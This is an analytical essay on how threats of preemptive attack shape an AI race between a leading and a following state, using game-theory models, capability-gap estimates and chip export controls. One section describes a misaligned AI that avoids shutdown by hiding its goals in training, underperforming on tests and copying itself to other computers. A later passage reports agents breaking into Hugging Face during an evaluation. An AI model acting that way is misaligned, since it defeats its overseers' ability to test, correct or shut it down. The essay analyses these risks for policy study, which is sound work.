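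A preemptive posture makes the trade-off worse. If the follower shares a list of its data centres to reassure the leader, an aggressive leader could use it to choose targets, and the follower doesn't know whether the leader is aggressive or peaceful. Inspections that wary rivals would have tolerated may become unacceptable once one of them has talked about strikes.

Katzke and Futerman describe a related dilemma for an American superintelligence project. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals can copy its work and keep pace, but if security keeps the spies out, rivals may decide to attack. A follower's project differs because the leader has little to gain from copying it and instead wants to know how close the follower is. By hiding this, a follower with excellent security may remove the leader's main reason for waiting.

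### Whether a frontier project is too large to hide

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because frontier projects are large. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an adaptation of their paper, says that energy use, computing clusters and the movements of well-known researchers would reveal a project.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of power for computing and capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If private researchers can measure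 a site so much smaller than the largest, governments are unlikely to miss a Chinese data centre the size of Colossus 2. However, the estimates relied partly on company disclosures, and a company that feared attack would disclose less.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The rest may be hidden, or the researchers may not have reached it yet. Still, the figure is a reason to doubt claims that satellite imagery reveals everything.

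It is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing, because one that trains a frontier model may look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the U.S. government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. Researchers' movements provide equally patchy evidence. A star scientist's disappearance from public life is a warning sign, but observers learn nothing from one who stays in the same job at the same company.

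The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a modest project can surprise governments. Its R1 model needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models, and its developers attributed the savings partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them. Being able to see DeepSeek's data centres would have done little to prevent this, because the advance was in the algorithms.

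More efficient algorithms would weaken the argument from size further. Rahman uses an estimate that the algorithms for pretraining, the stage that needs the most computing, become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that requires a 900-megawatt site today would require 300 megawatts next year and 100 the year after, with the same chips and training time. A follower with a small site still couldn't keep up with the frontier, because the leader benefits too, but it could eventually reach any fixed level of danger. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms or distributed training could make control harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

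Groups that pool computers over the internet don't seem close to that point. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier amounts of computing power this decade. A state with its own chips would face fewer obstacles. Even then, Rahman thinks chip tracking, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together expose a large dispersed operation.

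### Chinese secrecy and its motives

Chinese developers show little public sign of hiding from an attack. The leading ones release models that anyone can download. State media advertised the 40-city network, which would be unusual for a wartime reserve. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to roughly double its power, to 351 megawatts, by early 2028. A government that expected strikes soon would probably not add that much equipment at a site foreigners have already measured.

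When Chinese developers do disperse or conceal their work, they often have other reasons. *GeoPipe* attributes training across several sites to strained energy supplies, the need to keep data private when renting chips, and the difficulty of finding enough chips in one region. American companies have similar problems. Epoch AI reports that large connections to the American grid take more than 55 months to process, and that utilities are wary of supplying several gigawatts to one customer that might go bankrupt.

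Secrecy about chips is just as ambiguous. A company with smuggled processors would want to hide them from American export officials even if it had never considered that it might be attacked. Travel limits on AI staff could be meant to prevent foreign governments from detaining or recruiting them, or to stop them from taking trade secrets to a better-paid job.

How much extra a developer will pay to disperse a project helps to separate these motives. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus whenever they can get enough power for it, and to spread out mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts. A Chinese developer that divided a 200-megawatt project among many sites, in a region with plenty of electricity, would be paying extra for some other benefit, perhaps protection from attack or escape from export controls.

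### When the rival is an AI system

An AI system could also expect suppression. Rendall and colleagues, citing Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* among other works, describe a possible security dilemma between people and a misaligned system. People could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent, so they would have reason to act early. A system that expected to be shut down would have reason to act before they did. Either side might strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

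The system wouldn't need to be conscious or hostile for this to happen. A shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal, so avoiding one would be useful. Like a threatened state, it might conceal its goals by behaving well in training and its abilities by doing worse on tests than it could, and disperse by copying itself to other computers. Frontier systems can already often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour, though this is far from a planned campaign of concealment.

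Here too, a system that hid too much of its ability could bring about the outcome it was trying to avoid, because developers may retrain or discard a system that performs badly. Hiding only its goals would be less risky, since the system could still perform well.

Developers have far more access to their own systems than a leader has to a foreign laboratory. They can repeat a test thousands of times and change the system if they dislike the result. But Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards what a system does, that its reasons remain largely unknown, and that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. If developers penalise every sign of unwanted goals, they may remove the goals or only teach the system to stop showing them. Experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system before it was too powerful to stop.

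## Faster racing and the size of the lead

Hiding slows a follower down, but the fear that makes it hide can also make it work harder. The lead grows or shrinks depending on which effect is larger.

### Why a threatened follower may speed up

A leader's threat to stop a follower's project is credible only until the follower has a system that can deter or defeat an attack. A follower that takes the threat seriously therefore has a reason to build that system sooner, so that it spends fewer months vulnerable.

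Speed alone may not protect the follower much. Suppose the leader would attack only during the last six months of the follower's project, with a 10 percent chance of an attack each month. The follower then has a 53 percent chance of finishing undisturbed. Working 17 percent faster would cut its time in danger to 5.1 months and raise that chance to 58 percent. If it instead hid the project, and this slowed the work by 10 percent but halved the monthly chance of an attack, its chance of finishing undisturbed would be 71 percent. With these invented figures, a follower with good hiding places would gain more from hiding than from working faster.

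Fear probably adds more speed by freeing up resources. Katzke and Futerman imagine a state that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that a rival will build one if the state holds back. If the state considers living at the rival's mercy as bad as extinction, it will build. A follower might decide differently if it expected life under the leader's superintelligence to be tolerable, but that is hard to expect when the leader talks about suppressing its rivals.

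China has room to give AI more priority. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes AI as one of the Chinese Communist Party's many major priorities, and not clearly the top one. On this account, an American project aimed at a decisive advantage might prompt a matching Chinese effort, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept trying to outdo each other in space. Government backing could give a project cheap loans, electricity and priority access to scarce chips. But it can't supply chips the country doesn't have, and doubling a budget rarely doubles the pace of research.

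A frightened government may also become more willing to steal from the leader. *Against racing to AGI* puts today's AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale whose top levels are meant to withstand well-resourced states, and argues that quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival that stole a finished model could close most of the gap at once, if it had the skill to run and improve the model. Distillation closes less of the gap but is easier. A follower that relies on either method will slow down whenever the leader does.

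### How the lead changes

Suppose the leader needs *V* months to reach some capability and the follower needs *W*, so that the lead is *W* − *V*. A threat multiplies the follower's speed by (1 + *g*) because of extra effort, and by (1 − *c*) because of the concealment cost. The new lead is:

*W* / ((1 + *g*)(1 − *c*)) − *V*

The table shows what happens to a six-month lead when *V* is 12 and *W* is 18. In the last column, the leader also loses 10 percent of its own speed to defence, such as guarding its laboratories against retaliation, so it takes 13.3 months. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

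| Extra effort (*g*) | Concealment cost (*c*) | Follower finishes after | Lead | Lead if the leader also slows by 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months | 6 months | 4.7 months |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 15.4 months | 3.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 20 months | 8 months | 6.7 months |
| 70 percent | 10 percent | 11.8 months | Follower first by 0.2 months | Follower first by 1.6 months |

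The follower breaks even when (1 + *g*)(1 − *c*) = 1. Dividing by (1 − *c*) and subtracting 1 gives:

*g* = *c* / (1 − *c*)

If concealment slows a follower by 10 percent, extra effort must raise its speed by about 11 percent to make up the loss. If concealment slows it by 25 percent, the required increase is 33 percent. Training across many small sites could halve the follower's speed, and extra effort would then have to double it. A leader that wants to know whether its threats are shortening its lead should therefore look first at how much hiding slows the follower.

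A threat made years in advance could shorten the lead far more than one made near the end, because the same extra speed saves more time when more work remains. With *g* at 30 percent and *c* at 10 percent, the follower works 17 percent faster overall. If the leader is 36 months from the goal and the follower 42, this gain eliminates the whole six-month lead. If they are 3 and 9 months away, the leader keeps 4.7 months of its lead. However, the fear would have to last, and a leader with three years' warning has plenty of time to respond.

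A leader's natural response is to speed up as well. If both sides become 17 percent faster, the lead falls from 6 months to 5.1. The leader is still ahead by the same amount of work, but the rival can now do that work in less time. The leader would then have nearly a month less for the safety work it had hoped to do during its lead.

### When a follower would choose to race

This arithmetic takes the follower's extra effort as given. Game theorists study when a country would choose to make that effort, and the results differ across four recent models. None of the models includes attacks by either side, so the effects of a threat can be represented only as changes in the payoffs or in what each side believes.

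Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is normally smaller. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *k* for the added risk of catastrophe. Each country can expect:

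| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *k* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *k* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *k* |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *k*. When the gain is larger than *k*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When *k* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, and so is mutual acceleration. A country whose rival is already accelerating should always accelerate too, because it will lose *k* either way.

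If the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, a threat can't cause the follower to race, because it would race anyway. The danger arises near the boundary, where the follower only slightly prefers restraint. Let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 0.3 and *k* 18. The follower would gain 16 by accelerating against a restrained rival, which is less than *k*, so it will hold back if it trusts the leader to do the same. Now suppose the leader's threats convince the follower that coming second would be worse, and *B* falls to 5. The gain rises to 19, which exceeds *k*, and the follower accelerates.

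A conditional threat, to attack the follower only if it accelerates, can instead discourage acceleration, because the follower can avoid the expected damage by holding back. In the example, any expected loss above 1 is enough to make the follower hold back again, as long as the leader stays at baseline. If the leader is accelerating, the follower no longer saves *k* by holding back, and the expected loss has to exceed 19. A leader that races therefore needs a much stronger threat to restrain the follower than a leader that stays at baseline.

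Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* what a country earns from ordinary AI progress in that round if both hold back, and *F* what it earns if it alone accelerates. When each country has to commit to one pace throughout, restraint is stable if:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *k*) < *C* − *F*

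After the threat in the example, the second bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint must yield 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone in order to last. If the chance is 50 percent, it must yield 1 more. Leaders who say that AGI is very close, perhaps to attract investors or frighten legislators, therefore make restraint harder to sustain for everyone who believes them.

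If the countries can react to each other, each can also discourage the other from accelerating by promising to accelerate permanently in response. Abraham and colleagues note that such punishments work only if each side can detect the other's acceleration. A threat of preemption that leads the follower to hide its work weakens this deterrent, even if the follower doesn't speed up.

Katzke and Futerman model the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They think such a race is so likely to end in war, loss of control or the collapse of democratic government that no informed state would want to start one. In their model, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore makes sense only for a state that expects its rival to race, since it would then get 1 instead of 0.

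These payoffs imply that a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will, so cooperation can survive a great deal of mistrust. But if the leader's threats make being left behind worth −4 to the follower instead of 0, the follower needs to be 38 percent confident that the leader will cooperate. Threats also lower that confidence. If it falls from 50 percent to 30 percent, a follower that would have cooperated before the threat will race after it, even though it still thinks mutual restraint would be best.

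*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar position with a different argument. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being the only one to hold back 0. The paper then lowers the value of racing alone to 3 and of mutual racing to 1, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and a race is dangerous. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains something if its rival races, so even the slightest suspicion that its rival will race gives it enough reason to race too. Cooperation is much more fragile with these payoffs than in Katzke and Futerman's version.

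Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, include the size of the lead. Two states each decide whether to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", a number between 0 and 1. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states. The paper calculates how bad this loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before each state prefers to pause. If its rival is pausing, a state will pause too when the cost is at least:

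(winner's advantage / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

The rival's chance is what it would be if both states paused, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The formula leads to four "worlds". In one, both states pause, and in another, both race. In a third, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. In the fourth, labeled "Subversion" in the paper, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. When the two states are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome unless losing control would do great harm.

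The winner's advantage partly measures hostility, so a leader that makes threats raises the advantage. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, σ is 0.1, and losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, the follower pauses once this ratio reaches 2.2, so both states pause. If threats raise the advantage to 1, the follower pauses only once the ratio reaches 3.6, so it races while the leader still pauses. A cautious leader with a comfortable lead could therefore lose its rival's cooperation just by making threats.

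The result depends heavily on how governments rate the danger of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Most of their examples are Western, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would weigh that danger against an American threat. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

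In all of these models, a threat can cause a race only if the follower would otherwise have been willing to hold back. Threats therefore do the most harm if China is, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, not yet racing for superintelligence. If China had already decided to race, a threat could change how fast it is able to go, but would have little effect on its willingness to race.

### The measured gap between the United States and China

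Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a narrower comparison, covering only cyber tasks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It finds that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between leading open and closed models.

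A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests a larger lead. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but fell well short of the leading American models, and it couldn't complete the hardest levels of a benchmark built from Chrome browser flaws. The headline suggests distillation may be the reason. A follower that trains on a leader's answers may do well on common tasks but badly on rare, difficult ones, and broad indexes would then understate its lag.

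The best American and Chinese models differ in performance by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Chinese models could still be several months behind, because when models score close to the maximum on a test, even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score.

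Converting scores into months is also difficult, because laboratories release models at irregular intervals and a follower's score rarely matches any earlier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can date the gap from the frontier model that scored just above the follower, from the one that scored just below it, or from smooth lines drawn through all the scores. The first two methods give different answers, and scaling01 prefers the third.

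Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points since January 2026, which it puts at four months. But its figures also show the frontier rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both estimates may be right, since the frontier can move quickly in some months and slowly in others. They compare open and closed models rather than China and the United States, although many of the best open models are Chinese.

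These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. The real lead is bigger than estimated if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, and it could be smaller if China has a secret programme.

Even a modest speedup by the follower could remove much of a lead this size. Suppose the leader is a year from some dangerous capability and a threat makes the follower 17 percent faster overall. A seven-month lead, Epoch AI's average, would shrink to 4.2 months, and a four-month lead, its minimum, would shrink to 1.7. Starting with the minimum lead instead of the average therefore matters about as much as whether the follower reacts to the threat.

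### Chip export controls as the nearest observed case

No leader has yet attacked a rival's AI project to preserve its lead, so there is no direct record of how followers respond. The closest case is the American effort to deny China advanced chips. On 7 October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that were still legal to sell to China. More recently the government has loosened the rules and allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

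There is good evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had little reason to make American policy look effective. Chip smuggling also suggests that the controls hurt, since buyers wouldn't need smugglers if they could easily get the chips at home. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler did have a reason to make the controls look effective, and his 2025 forecast is a poor guide to Chinese production now. Still, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only a small fraction of the capacity of the largest American one.

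The evidence that the controls spurred China on is harder to interpret. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two combined. But it had created those in 2014 and 2019, before the controls of 2022, so it was already committed to making its own chips. Huawei surprised Washington in 2023 with a phone whose processor the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had made simpler 7-nanometre chips before October 2022, though perhaps the controls gave it a more determined customer.

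Private spending is no clearer as evidence. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence. But American companies have also announced enormous investments, and no foreign government has cut off their chips. Caixin Global cites a Stanford figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States. Alibaba may be investing for the same reasons as its American competitors.

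DeepSeek's efficient algorithms are the most commonly cited example of chip export controls backfiring. A company short of chips has a reason to use them well, but American companies also save money by making training more efficient. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, so its success is partly evidence that the early controls still let China buy capable chips.

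The gap between the two countries' models can't settle the question, because nobody knows what it would have been without the controls. A steady gap could mean that the controls had little effect, or that they had two large effects that offset each other. If the controls slowed China by 25 percent and alarm then sped it up by 33 percent, the lead would be about the same as without the controls. The narrower gap that AISI found on cyber tasks is consistent with the view that pressure made China move faster, but also with weaker enforcement, better distillation and a decision by Chinese developers to work harder on cyber skills.

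The shortage of chips is well documented, but the extra effort it provoked is mostly inferred. The controls have probably slowed China's AI developers so far while strengthening the case for a Chinese chip industry. That industry may eventually give China a supply of chips that the United States can't cut off, in which case the United States will have gained time now by giving up some of its influence later.

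### Why denying chips differs from threatening an attack

Export controls directly reduce a follower's computing power whether or not the follower is frightened, while a threat slows the follower only if it reacts by hiding or holding back. Comparing the two is therefore generous to preemptive threats. Even the controls have uncertain effects on the lead, and a threat has less to offset whatever extra effort it provokes because it removes no computing power.

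The follower can also respond differently to export controls than to a threat of attack. A country short of chips can build factories, stockpile, smuggle or write better algorithms, and it can do most of this in the open. It has no reason to build data centres underground unless it is hiding illegal chips. The controls even help its chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor from the home market, whereas a threat to bomb data centres brings them no new customers.

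Export controls also create less of a deadline than a threat of attack does. A Chinese company that waits another year for chips loses a year, but a company that expects an attack could lose the whole project if it is slow at the wrong moment. A government can also loosen a control by issuing a licence, as Washington did with the H200, whereas a rival that has heard talk of air strikes can't easily be sure the danger has passed. So the record of the controls probably understates how much urgency a believable threat of attack would create. It also provides very little evidence of how much concealment would set a rival back, since the controls gave most Chinese developers no reason to scatter their work.

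The two kinds of pressure can work together, because a threat would shorten the leader's lead by less while the chip controls were working well. When chips are scarce, a frightened government can't turn all its extra money into extra computing, which limits *g*. Scarcity also raises *c*, since dispersed training slows a developer more if it can't buy extra chips to compensate. The leader would lose this protection if it sold the follower better chips, or if the follower learned to make enough of its own.

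## Safety practice under threat

Cutting safety work is a tempting way for a threatened follower to finish sooner, because a project that skips a test usually looks no worse until something goes wrong. A leader that sees the follower gaining may then start skipping tests too.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

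A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when the maximum μ is small, but this rarely works when μ is large.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Both will choose the same safety level, and each will win half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

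*se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take no risks if *e* is below μ/2. Above that, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2*e*). With μ at 1, a threat that raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.4 would add no risk in this model, but one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the chance of disaster from zero to 37.5 percent. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 50 percent.

With more than two teams, the number of teams replaces the 2 in the formula. Three teams with an enmity of 0.8 face a 58 percent chance of disaster. If the leader's threats drove one team out, the risk would fall to 50 percent even if the enmity between the remaining two rose to 1. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. A leader that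 could scare weak projects into quitting might therefore make the race safer, but the rival that worries Washington most is also the least likely to quit.

### Whether a threat raises enmity

Enmity in this model concerns what happens after the race. A threat to sabotage a follower's data centres during the race therefore raises enmity only if it convinces the follower that coming second would be worse, as it does in the earlier race models.

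A threat does not always raise enmity. Katzke and Futerman imagine a state that dreads being at a rival's mercy as much as extinction. Its enmity is already 1, the highest value in the model, because Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A threat could also lower enmity relative to disaster if it convinced the follower that misaligned AI was dangerous enough for another state to risk war over. But a follower that distrusts the leader would probably treat the talk of misalignment as an excuse.

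Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but a threat should raise the follower's enmity more than the leader's. If both teams in the two-team example start with an enmity of 0.5, with μ at 1, and a threat raises only the follower's to 0.8, the follower cuts its safety level from 1 to about 0.78. The leader's enmity is unchanged, but it still cuts its own safety level to about 0.86, because winning safely is now harder and a win by the less careful follower is worth less to it. The chance of disaster rises from zero to about 18 percent, and about a third of that comes from the leader's own AI.

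This result depends on both sides caring about disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an AI arms race in which each side's security is its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. Alignment slows the growth of capability, and the formula leaves out any harm from misalignment, so each side cuts alignment to the minimum however small the rivalry coefficient is. A threat couldn't make safety any worse in that model, and governments that cared only about relative capability would be dangerous even if nobody threatened them.

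### What secrecy does to caution

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information can increase the danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners will help. Driving a follower into hiding would not necessarily make the race safer, because a hidden project still knows a good deal about itself. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams.

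| μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 0.8 | 37.5 percent | 63 percent | 59 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 percent | 12 percent | 24 percent |
| 3 | 1 | 0 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |

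Concealment moves the teams from the last column, where all capabilities are public, to the one before it, where each team knows only its own. This raises the risk or leaves it unchanged when μ is 1, and halves it when μ is 3. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins unless its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if it sees a rival close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

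A threat would probably increase both enmity and secrecy. Whether the risk then rises or falls depends on μ, the ratio of the spread in teams' capabilities to what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If capabilities could differ by up to six months and dropping every precaution would save two, μ is 3. If a threat raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 and made capabilities secret, the risk would rise from 42 percent to 63 percent when μ is 1, but fall from 16 percent to 12 percent when μ is 3. If making an advanced system safe would take years, μ is far below 1 and secrecy offers little protection, but nobody knows how long that work would take.

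Armstrong and colleagues compare the no-information case with AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. That comparison is much weaker now that developers can estimate how much their systems will improve with more computing power. As developers learn more about their own prospects, the no-information case, which is the safest, stops applying.

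Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. The team with the higher score no longer always wins. Its chance of winning is:

*e*<sup>*mk*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*mk*</sup>)

Here *k* is its margin over the rival, *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, and *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. When *m* is 6, a margin of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a margin of 0.5 gives 95 percent. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety then increases the chance of winning by more.

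Luck also changes the result about secrecy. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. In less decisive races, openness is safer because rivals that can see they are far apart have less reason to compete. The paper's historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that a state can race to catch a rival that is actually behind. It is only weak evidence about precautions, because the paper doesn't measure whether the Americans built their missiles less safely.

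The paper also considers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI better than the original one, because a misaligned system could escape from the second-placed laboratory as easily as from the first. If both teams' precautions count equally and luck plays no part, the safety level in the earlier example with an enmity of 0.8 falls from 0.625 to 0.375. Each team takes fewer precautions because it now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

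Secrecy can also weaken caution by making it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that approach a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### Followers that are close behind

A follower's position in the race matters as well as its hostility. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is close, it uses the technology while still behind, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. By this account, the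 most dangerous follower is a capable one that can still win but doesn't expect to if it is cautious. China's developers, a few months behind on most measures, are in roughly that position, so the level of hostility could determine how they behave.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The paper concludes that competition, and not just attitudes to risk, shaped these choices. The players weren't governments, and no real disaster was at stake. Still, if rivals respond to unsafe choices in kind, a leader that cuts corners in public will lead them to do the same.

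### How a threatened project comes to take less care

Enmity isn't needed for a threat to reduce testing. Suppose a follower has finished training a system that would cause a disaster with 15 percent probability if released at once, and with 5 percent probability after three months of tests. It values success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a win by the leader at 0.5. If nobody is threatening it, it will test, because 0.95 is better than 0.85. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that the leader destroys the project before release and goes on to win. The follower has a 73 percent chance of completing its tests, so waiting is worth:

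0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83

Releasing the system untested is worth 0.85 to the follower, so it skips the tests, even though it doesn't dislike the leader any more than before. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the system protects its owner from attack as soon as it is released. Without that protection, the follower would gain nothing by hurrying.

A hidden project also has trouble using outside evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Rendall and colleagues cite its report as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards. A developer whose project was a state secret could hardly have given METR access. It could use its own inspectors, but they would work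 for the government that set the deadline.

Secrecy is also likely to reduce the number of safety researchers with access. Officials who fear spies will admit as few people as possible, and a researcher who openly doubts the programme may look like a security risk. The Manhattan Project shows that a closed group can still check its work. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely. But they remained worried until after the first test, and almost nobody outside could check their reasoning. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's choice of speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

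Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an accident at a secret Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which caused an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 100 people. This one case can't show that secret laboratories are less safe than open ones. A hidden project has an extra reason to avoid some accidents, because an explosion or outbreak would reveal its location to the leader. That incentive does little to prevent misalignment, which may cause no visible trouble until a system is in use.

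The last route is through political leaders who would rather gamble than lose. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

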